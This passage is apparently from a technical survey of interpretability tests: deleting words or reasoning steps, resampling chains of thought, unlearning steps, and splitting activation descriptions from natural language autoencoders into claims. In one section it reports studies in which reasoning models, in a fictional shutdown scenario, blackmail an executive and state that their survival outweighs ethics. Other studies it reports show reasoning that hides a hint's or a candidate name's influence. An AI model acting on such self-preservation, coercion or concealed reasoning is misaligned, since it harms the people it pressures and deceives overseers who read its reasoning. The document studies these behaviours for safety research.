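2. Restore the units in reverse order until the output reaches a chosen threshold. The restored units form a sufficient set.
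3. Set those units aside and search the rest, until what remains is no longer sufficient.

The first pass over 100 words takes 5,050 runs of the model. Starting with the full text helps when units work together. A search that started with an empty text would have no basis for choosing which unit to add first, because no single unit changes the spam filter's label. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate sets of words that were each enough for a model to predict a good rating for aroma.

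In the spam message, the search might find {B, C} and set both units aside. A isn't sufficient alone, so the search stops and never reports "winner". Carter and colleagues don't allow sets to overlap. This keeps the search manageable and the list short, but {A, C} and {B, C} can't both appear.

The search may also miss the smallest set. It guarantees only that no single unit can be removed from a set it returns without changing the label. Suppose the message also contained "lottery", and that word alone was enough for the spam label. Deleting it from the full message would not change the label, so the search might discard it early and return {B, C} first.

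**Grouping.** Testing whole paragraphs or sentences leaves fewer units to test. Hierarchical attribution scores large blocks of text first and then looks inside the important ones. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists it among the existing ways to save computation. If "winner" and "prize" are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph changes nothing, so the search may skip both. If they are in the same paragraph, deleting it removes the label, but deleting single words inside it still won't show why.

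Watson and colleagues grouped the text of emails into ten parts, such as the sender's address and the subject line. They see having to simplify this way as an advantage, because people struggle to keep more than seven things in mind. That is a good reason to keep an explanation short, but the model may still respond to combinations of words within a subject line, and you can't find those by testing the line as a whole.

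Testing combinations also makes unfamiliar inputs a bigger problem, because it removes more text at once. To show that two words are sufficient in a 100-word message, researchers have to remove the other 98. Small necessary sets are easier to test, since deleting "winner" and "prize" leaves 98 words in place. Shapley values fall in between because they add units in random order, so about half of a unit's comparisons use texts with more than half of the units missing.

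Carter and colleagues replaced missing words with an average vector instead of zeros, because zeros changed the predictions more. Greedy search also adds the risk that a minimal sufficient set is a fragment the model happens to handle oddly, because the search selects fragments that keep the output high. Feng and colleagues, for example, reduced a question to "did" with a similar search. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masked fine-tuning should reduce this risk, though only for the fine-tuned model.

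## How are the steps of written reasoning tested one by one?

A model writes each step of its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, after reading the earlier steps. Deleting a step can therefore change what the model writes next, whereas deleting a word from a film review leaves the other words unchanged. In the example about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model can still copy "Austin" from the second step if someone deletes the first. If someone deletes both and lets the model continue, it may write them again.

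Every test therefore needs a rule for what happens to the later steps. If they stay fixed, the test measures how much the answer depends on the tested step given the rest of the text. If the model writes them again, the test also measures how that step influences the later reasoning.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four tests:

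| Test | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain after each sentence and ask for the answer | Do the later sentences still change the answer? |
| Mistake | Make one sentence false and let the model write the rest | Does the answer follow the content? |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? |
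| Filler | Replace the chain with dots | Does the extra computation help by itself? |

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model used the false number and calculated 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%.

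The main model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, four of which are shown in the table. The scores for truncation and mistakes are roughly the share of altered chains that led to a different answer, averaged over all positions in the chain.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
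| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a step can be load-bearing for an answer without making it more likely to be correct. Low scores can just mean that the questions were easy. The model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly without any reasoning. On seven of the eight question collections, reasoning changed a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the large model's.

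Replacing the written reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording it barely changed accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning seems to come from its content. The dots are weaker evidence, because long rows of dots are unlike the model's training data.

None of the four tests isolates a step. Truncation removes a step together with everything after it, as the formula in *LIFT* (2025) makes clear:

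truncation score of step *i* = log *p*(answer | question, all steps) − log *p*(answer | question, steps before *i*)

The mistake test changes only one sentence, but the model may correct the mistake. The answer then stays the same even though the sentence affected the model's reasoning. Later researchers compared the model's answers just before and just after a sentence, replaced sentences with text the model might have written, or changed the model instead of the text.

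### Resampling one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the replacement. To test a sentence *S*ᵢ, they follow these steps:

1. Keep the chain up to just before *S*ᵢ, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep the chain up to and including *S*ᵢ, and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the continuations without *S*ᵢ, keep only those whose new sentence *T*ᵢ differs from *S*ᵢ in meaning.
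4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

To judge meaning, they turn each sentence into a vector with a separate language model. Two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the dataset. The importance of the sentence is then

importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*[*p*(answer | *T*ᵢ differs from *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*ᵢ kept)]

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. Suppose 80% of the continuations with a sentence end in "19" and 20% in "20". With a different sentence in its place, 30% end in "19" and 70% in "20". The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. Two sets of samples always differ a little by chance, so even a sentence with no effect usually scores slightly above zero.

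The method avoids the main problem with deletion, because the model's input never has a gap in it. But it takes a lot of computation. The chains in the experiment averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so testing every sentence of one chain requires around 14,400 continuations and perhaps 30 million tokens.

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each. Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step had the highest importance. Sentences that recall facts or perform calculations had lower importance, although calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences.

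The ranking changed when the researchers made the model stop and answer just before and just after each sentence. Calculations had the largest effect on these answers because they bring the model closer to an answer it can state. A plan may not affect an immediate answer but still determine which calculations follow.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut, five digits times four, which gives 20. In the 13th sentence it switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. The share of correct continuations rose sharply at that sentence. Having the model answer immediately after the sentence did not reveal its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

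The researchers compared resampling with a test that blocks attention from later sentences to an earlier one. The two measures of how sentences affect each other were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Still, these correlations give only modest support to either method's account of how the sentences affect each other.

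The most important types of sentence may also depend on the task. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the analysis to problems whose premises contradict common knowledge. Recalled facts and expressions of doubt mattered most until the prompt told the model to begin by acknowledging that the premises were counterfactual. Plans and calculations then mattered most. The method also works on text other than reasoning, such as the descriptions of activations in *NLA Thought Anchors*.

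### Steps that come back

A model may replace a sentence with something different and then make the original point three sentences later. The score will be low even if the point is essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample again wherever the content reappears, until it stays away. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then calculate importance using only chains where the content is absent throughout:

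importance++(*S*ᵢ) = *D*[*p*(answer | no sentence from *i* onward resembles *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*ᵢ kept)]

The researchers tested this on a fictional scenario in which an AI model working for a company reads emails revealing that it will soon be shut down and that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

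Some chains contain statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". They were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, although a reader might take them as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were more important. Under the original formula, the types of sentence had differed little in importance.

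Plans may have scored high in importance because of how the chains were selected. Chains that never contain a blackmail plan are naturally ones where the model decided on something else, so selecting them could make the plan look like the cause of the decision when it only expressed a decision already made. The result for self-preservation is harder to explain this way, since selection would be more likely to create a difference than to hide one. That result shows that statements about self-preservation had little effect on the outcome, but not that the models had no internal tendency to preserve themselves.

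Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning chains had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences chosen from the model's own continuations at the insertion point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

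Right around the insertion, however, the model changed its plan almost as often after a handwritten sentence (64.7%) as after one of its own (67.4%). Much of the difference in outcomes must therefore arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its earlier plan when an inserted sentence does not fit. For the same reason, tests that insert handwritten mistakes may underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

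### Necessary and sufficient steps

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply Pearl's probabilities to steps. They start with a chain that leads to the correct answer, so the whole chain is sufficient. For each step, a model writes *k* new versions of the chain from that point on, without the step's content. Another model scores each version for correctness and logical soundness:

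score of a step = 1 − average score of the *k* new versions

If the versions without a step are still sound, the procedure drops that step as unnecessary. The table shows the average number of steps before and after this removal.

| Model that wrote the chain | School problems (GSM-8k) | Harder problems (MATH-500) | Competition problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 23.9 → 3.0 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 108.7 → 76.7 |
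| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 → 3.2 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 157.8 → 68.3 |

In these experiments, one model wrote the chain and another wrote the replacements, so a low score shows that the second model could do without the step. Accuracy also rose, for example from 43.3% to 56.7% for QwQ on the competition problems. But the procedure uses the correct answer while it prunes, so this doesn't show that a model would reason better with fewer steps.

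Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, keep the later steps fixed and look for the smallest set of steps that is enough for the model to answer correctly. They use only problems that the model usually gets wrong without reasoning. They first remove sentences that give the answer away and cut the chain at the earliest point where it is sufficient. Then they try removing one step at a time. They keep a removal if at least four of five sampled answers are still correct and the model would still be fairly likely to write the remaining text.

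The order in which steps are removed affects the result, so the researchers compared three orders across five models. The table shows how much of the chain remained after the removals.

| Order of removal | HARP problems | MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| By influence on later steps, measured with gradients | 23–28% | 18–31% |
| Random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
| By importance according to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32–41% | 31–43% |

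About three quarters of the steps could be removed. But ordering the steps randomly worked nearly as well as ordering them by gradients, and slightly better for one model on the HARP problems. Many different subsets of a chain are apparently sufficient, and redundant steps can replace each other, as redundant words can. So a step's absence from the final set doesn't show that the model ignored it.

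Reading the text was a poor way to find the important steps. Gemini labeled them with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained on the reasoning model's activations reached at least 80%. The labels came from the gradient method, which also uses the model's internals, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels to check for circularity. They also tried to sort the surviving steps by function but got no clear result.

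Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step in two contexts. They make small changes to the numbers in a step and ask for the answer right after it. In one version the earlier steps are intact, and in the other their numbers are altered too. Let *p* be the probability of the answer that the model gave after the full chain:

necessity = *p*(earlier steps intact, step intact) − *p*(earlier steps intact, step altered)

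sufficiency = *p*(earlier steps altered, step intact) − *p*(earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) ÷ 2

Suppose altering a step lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is (0.02 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.16. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have missed most of the effect, because those steps make up for the altered one.

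Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were checks of earlier work. When the earlier steps contained altered numbers, a model could write out a correct check and still give the wrong answer.

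"Decorative" is too strong a word for some of these steps. The test requires an immediate answer, so it has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found. For example, a decision to convert a number to decimal will score close to zero if the model can't yet answer with or without it.

Pruning results support the scores, but only for a fixed text. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. However, the remaining steps may include calculations that the model would never have made without a plan that was removed. A plan can therefore be load-bearing for what the model writes next, even if it can be removed after the calculations are written.

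The text of a step also doesn't determine whether the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations of altered steps that a model had ignored. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, this changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size.

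### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a fact from the text doesn't remove it from the model. In the example about Dallas, the model can answer "Austin" without reading either step if it already knows both facts. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore train the model to forget one step at a time:

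1. Ask the model for a chain of thought and split it into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to assign a lower probability to the content words of one sentence, while limiting changes to its other behavior.
3. Ask the copy the original question, without any written reasoning.
4. Start again with a fresh copy for the next sentence.

Their hard score counts a chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer. Their soft score measures how much unlearning a step lowers the probability of the original answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) adds the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned. If two of five steps change it, the hard score is 1 and the share is 0.4. The share is more detailed, but it penalizes a model that can reach the same answer in several ways, since unlearning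 one of them may not change the answer.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Between 22% and 71% of chains passed the hard test. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the share of chains that passed was higher than the share where an inserted mistake changed the answer. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, 39.6% of chains passed the hard test, while an inserted mistake changed the answer in 16.2%.

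Some of the changed answers may be side effects of the unlearning. The researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and on average between 0.5% and 5% of the answers changed. If a chain has five steps and each round of unlearning has a 4% chance of changing an unrelated answer, about 18% of chains would pass by accident. Most of the observed rates are well above this, but the lowest is only 22%.

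When an answer did change, the reasoning usually changed as well. Another language model judged that the new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and questions. Participants' ratings of how well individual steps supported the answer correlated only weakly with the soft score (0.15).

The test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also notes. So it leaves out many of the problems where written reasoning matters most. Facts are also easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The altered model never reads the original chain, so the result is about the knowledge a step expresses and can't show whether the model used the sentence itself when it wrote its answer.

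### Steps that matter but mislead

A step can change the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. They selected 40 questions where the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each chose a chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

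They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The copied sentences were therefore load-bearing for the answer, but a reader would not have learned from them that a hint had shaped the reasoning. One trace of the hint was a 30% drop in the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction.

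The same problem can occur without a deliberate hint. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates whose resumes were identical except for the name. The reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. But on average, differences in the kinds of sentences it contained accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. For example, calling a candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. Such a sentence can influence the decision without showing why the model wrote it for one candidate and not another.

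### Rationales written after the answer

Deleting sentences can't test a free-text rationale written after the answer, so researchers change the input and check whether the answer and the rationale change together. One of two such tests that Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023 inserts words into the input until the prediction changes, then checks whether the new rationale mentions them. If adding the word "French" to a film review changes the label from positive to negative, and the model explains that the acting is weak, the rationale has left out a word that the prediction depended on.

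The other test checks whether the reasons in the rationale are sufficient for the model's prediction. It builds a new input from those reasons and checks whether the model makes the same prediction. A different prediction suggests that the reasons were not sufficient, although the new input may also differ from the original in other ways.

Tutek and colleagues object that tests which change the input or the context are invalid if the input can affect the prediction without going through the explanation. It always can when the rationale comes after the answer. A rationale that mentions the inserted word may therefore still be unfaithful, because the model could have noticed the word separately when it wrote the rationale. The objection is weaker when a rationale fails the test, since it has left out a word that changed the prediction, however the word did so.

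*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) extends comprehensiveness and sufficiency to models that answer questions about images. It finds the parts of the image and question that mattered most for writing the explanation, then tests how much the answer depends on them. In one example, a model's answer is that people in a picture are playing tennis, and its explanation is "They are holding tennis rackets." The explanation drew mainly on the rackets, but the answer also drew on the people and the net, so removing the rackets might not change the answer.

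A third measure, Attribution-Similarity, compares how important each part of the input is to the answer with how important it is to the explanation. Ambsdorf checked it by removing inputs that let the model write an explanation without using the features behind its answer, which should have made the explanations more faithful. Both datasets had text and images, but the measure rose only for the text in one of them. It also did not always agree with the two deletion scores. Even a perfect match would not show that an explanation is faithful, because two processes can rely on the same parts of an image and use them differently.

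## How can a text explanation of an activation be split into testable claims?

Unlike reasoning steps, which the model itself takes as input, an NLA's description goes only to the reconstructor. The effect of deleting a claim from the description therefore depends on how the reconstructor has learned to use text.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make three copies of a language model to build an NLA. One copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Another becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the third becomes the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation.

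The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets, with the activation itself inserted at one position instead of a word. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. Its input includes the description but not the original activation or the text that produced it. A learned linear layer converts the reconstructor's activation at the end of its prompt into the reconstruction.

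Training has three stages:

1. Run the unchanged copy on ordinary text and record its activations at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Cut other texts off at random points, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
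3. Have the verbalizer describe new activations. Reward it for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions.

Without the second stage, called the warm start, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even though the reconstructions improved. The third stage penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from the kind of text it learned to write in the second.

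Both models minimize the same squared error:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activations to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the error equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it depends only on their directions.

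To make the loss easier to interpret, they compare it with the loss from always guessing the mean activation, *h̄*. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

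The loss rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld distinguish text that helps the reconstructor from text that explains what the activation does.

Activation oracles also turn activations into text, but they answer a specific question about the activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", instead of writing an open-ended description. An oracle's answer usually needs little splitting because it addresses one point. But an oracle has no reconstructor, so researchers can't compare reconstruction scores before and after deleting a claim. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by up to 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists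 invented content and vagueness among the method's main problems.

Researchers can use oracles to check claims in other text. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model wrote fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. An oracle that read the model's activations flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

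### What makes a good unit

Fact-checking researchers have split text into claims for years. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a generated biography into short factual statements and reports the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable statements and keeps their qualifications, such as dates and places.

The way a text is split affects its score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, written by 12 language models about each of 500 people. The FActScores differed between methods. One method produced an average of 20.0 statements per biography that the biography itself supported, while another produced 42.3.

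The same problem affects any percentage of load-bearing claims. Suppose a description contains ten claims and the reconstruction depends on one of them, or 10%. If another method splits the remaining nine claims into 19, the percentage falls to 5%, although neither the description nor the reconstructor has changed. Results from different splitting methods are therefore hard to compare.

Wanner and colleagues illustrate three requirements for a split with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A good split has four claims: that he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. "Babbage was a French mathematician" is not atomic, because it combines two claims. Leaving out the claim that he was a food critic would make the coverage incomplete. Adding that he was a dancer would introduce a claim that isn't in the sentence. The split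 only has to reflect the sentence, so it doesn't matter at this stage whether Babbage was French.

Each failure causes a problem in a deletion test. Deleting a combined claim can't show which part mattered, and a claim missing from the list never gets tested. An invented claim has no matching text in the description to delete. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Only 86% of the claims from one grammar-based method had such support. For example, the method derived the claim "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

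Splitting an explanation as finely as possible can produce claims that are hard to understand on their own. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A method that splits it into minimal facts produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim false. *TriQua* instead extracts a core fact, attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, and scores each part separately. This agreed better with human scores than treating the fact and its qualifiers as one claim.

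Claims taken from a description of an activation may also need rewriting so that each can be understood alone. A reconstructor given only the claim "It must be completed" can't identify what "it" refers to. Changing the claim to "The dynasty's name must be completed" fixes this, but adds the information that the text mentions a dynasty, which can overlap with other claims.

**The claims shouldn't overlap.** In fact checking, overlapping claims mainly cause the same information to be counted twice. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with the club Corinthians. Their method may attach "played for Corinthians" to both trophies, so they count it only once. In a deletion test, overlapping claims hide dependence because deleting one leaves the shared information in the other, as with the redundant words in the spam message.

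Overlap can be harder to notice when one claim entails another. Wanner and colleagues found splits in which each claim repeats the previous one and adds a detail. For example, a split might include the claims that John Nash earned a degree, that he earned a degree in mathematics, and that he earned a degree in mathematics in 1948. Deleting either of the first two removes no information, because the third entails both.

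Researchers usually state these requirements in a prompt. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), for example, prompts for facts that stand alone and don't overlap. But the examples in a prompt may matter more than the instructions. When Wanner and colleagues gave a model the same examples with two differently worded instructions, it split the sentence about Nash the same way both times. The resulting claims should be checked both individually and as a list. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has human annotators check whether each fact is accurate and complete, and whether the facts together cover the sentence without repeating each other.

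A list of claims could meet all these requirements and still be a poor substitute for the original description, because the reconstructor was trained on text in a particular style. NLA descriptions keep the short paragraphs and topic headings of the warm-start summaries, while a list of plain sentences looks different. One can check for this problem by joining the claims back together and scoring the result. If the original description scores 0.70 and the rejoined claims score 0.55, the split has lost content or style that the reconstructor used. Tests on the rejoined claims would then be measuring a different text from the original description.

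The alternative is to use the list only as a guide and edit the original description, which preserves its style but requires the editor to find every place where a claim appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to edit every paragraph of the description to change the couplet's rabbit to a mouse, and they also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The unit they tested was an idea that ran through the whole description, so editing a single sentence would have left most of it in place.

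### Kinds of claim

Claims differ in how specific they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from NLA descriptions and sort them into themes, named entities and details. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a theme. The claim that the text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong is about a named entity, and an alleged quotation from the text is a detail.

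A description can be right about the theme and wrong about the details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) quotes a text which states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text gives someone's real name, but all three versions of the name it offered, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", were wrong. Splitting the description separates the correct theme from the invented names. Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for their themes rather than for individual claims.

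Denamganaï offers a way to measure how much a claim rules out:

informativeness = −log₂(share of activations for which the claim is true)

"The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so its informativeness is zero. A claim that is true of one activation in 1,024 has an informativeness of 10 bits. The bits from independent claims add up. Truth alone is a poor goal for descriptions, partly because vague claims are more likely to be true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA for the open model Qwen3-8B and added a reward for claims that a judge could verify. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they limited it to a short final phase.

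Claims also differ in what they are about. Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of truth:

- **The input.** The conversation alone settles whether "the user asks about trademark compliance" is true.
- **The activation.** A claim belongs here if it holds for every run of the model that could have produced the same activation.
- **The model's processing.** This covers everything true of the whole run, including what the model computes, plans or intends.

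These categories overlap, but a claim can be true of the input without being true of the activation. For example, a conversation might mention a city whose name is no longer encoded in the activation at the layer under study. If the verbalizer names the city, the claim is true of the text, but the verbalizer could only have guessed it.

Claims about how a model processes its input are harder to check than claims about the input itself. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a black square marks an option in each of about 30 multiple-choice questions, and the description should reveal whether the marked options are correct. Anyone with the questions can check whether they are. Bazzani and Mossing instead mark the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the 31st, then use the description to judge whether the mark influenced the model's wrong answer. Reading the questions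 can't settle that, so they remove the misleading mark and see whether the answer changes.

Lek and colleagues assign truth labels only to claims about the input, not to claims about hidden computation or upcoming text. A judge model marks each claim about the input as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and must quote the source for the first two labels. The researchers report both the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported and the share of the text that these claims occupy. The two measures can differ widely. For one of their NLAs, trained on Gemma-3-12B, they were 77.8% and 44.2%.

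### Splitting a description of a Korean chronicle

The published material on the Joseon dynasty includes a complete five-paragraph summary, which makes a useful example. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it for the warm start after reading the text itself, so it is not the output of an NLA, but it has the format that verbalizers learn to imitate. The text describes a political purge and breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". The main claims in the summary are:

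| | Claim | Specificity | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | The text is a formal historical chronicle. | Theme | Input |
| J2 | The text mentions the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. | Entity | Input |
| J3 | The title of the Annals appears twice earlier in the text. | Detail | Input |
| J4 | The text describes arrests on November 15, 1519. | Detail | Input |
| J5 | The text is about to describe a cabinet meeting on the day after the arrests. | Detail | Input and upcoming text |
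| J6 | The next words must complete the dynasty's name. | Detail | Upcoming text |
| J7 | The account of the meeting will probably include dialogue. | Detail | Upcoming text |

The list still has problems. J3 entails J2, so deleting J2 alone leaves the mention of the Annals in place. J6 appears in both the first and last paragraphs of the summary, so an editor would have to remove it from both. J5 combines a fact about the text with a prediction. It could be split into two claims, that the meeting took place the next day and that an account of it comes next, but both would have to mention the meeting.

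The claims about upcoming text are ambiguous. J7 could mean that dialogue will follow, which the rest of the chronicle would confirm or refute. It could also mean that the model is predicting dialogue, a claim about the model's processing that could be true even if no dialogue follows. Whoever splits the description has to choose a reading before labeling the claim true or false.

### Necessity and sufficiency of a claim

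FVE is an average over many activations, while a test of one description needs a score for a single activation. One option is to use the same formula without averaging the error. Let *z* be the description, *ĥ*(*z*) the reconstruction from it, and *V* the average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² over many activations. Then

*q*(*z*) = 1 − ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖² ÷ *V*

and the average of *q* over many activations is the FVE. For a claim *c*,

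necessity = *q*(*z*) − *q*(*z* without *c*)

sufficiency = *q*(*c* alone) − *q*(empty text)

Suppose a description scores 0.70 with the claim and 0.66 without it, while the claim alone scores 0.30 and an empty text scores 0.05. The claim's necessity is 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04, and its sufficiency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The claim contains much of the information used for reconstruction, but the other claims can nearly replace it. A higher sufficiency score here means that the claim is more sufficient, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score for rationales.

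Dingeto uses a different scale, based on the cosine between the activation and the reconstruction after subtracting an average activation from both:

score = (cosine − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 at chance, which is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. Dingeto counts a claim as load-bearing for the reconstruction if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold, and reports results for thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10.

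The empty text is a questionable baseline for sufficiency. The reconstructor was trained on descriptions several paragraphs long, so both an empty text and a single sentence are out-of-distribution inputs. If the empty text produces a very poor reconstruction, almost any sentence will look sufficient by comparison. A better baseline would be a statement that is true of every activation, such as "the model is processing text", or a claim of the same length from a description of a different activation.

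These baselines can give very different results. Lek and colleagues had a language model answer questions about a text using only its NLA description. Late in training, the right description raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 compared with no description, and by about 1.2 to 2.4 compared with the description of a similar text with a different answer. Most of the second difference arose because the wrong description lowered the log-probability below its level with no description. Comparing a claim with a misleading one would inflate its measured sufficiency in the same way.

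A claim can also carry information that *q* can't detect. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that calls it horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But left and right are opposites, so their average is zero, and the reconstructor has no better single guess than before. For vectors of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

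2 − 2‖*μ*‖

where *μ* is the average of the remaining possibilities. Here *μ* is zero with or without the description, so the error stays at 2. The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, measures how well a description helps a model remove noise from the activation, and it does give credit for such information. Under the standard score, a claim with no measurable necessity may still be informative.

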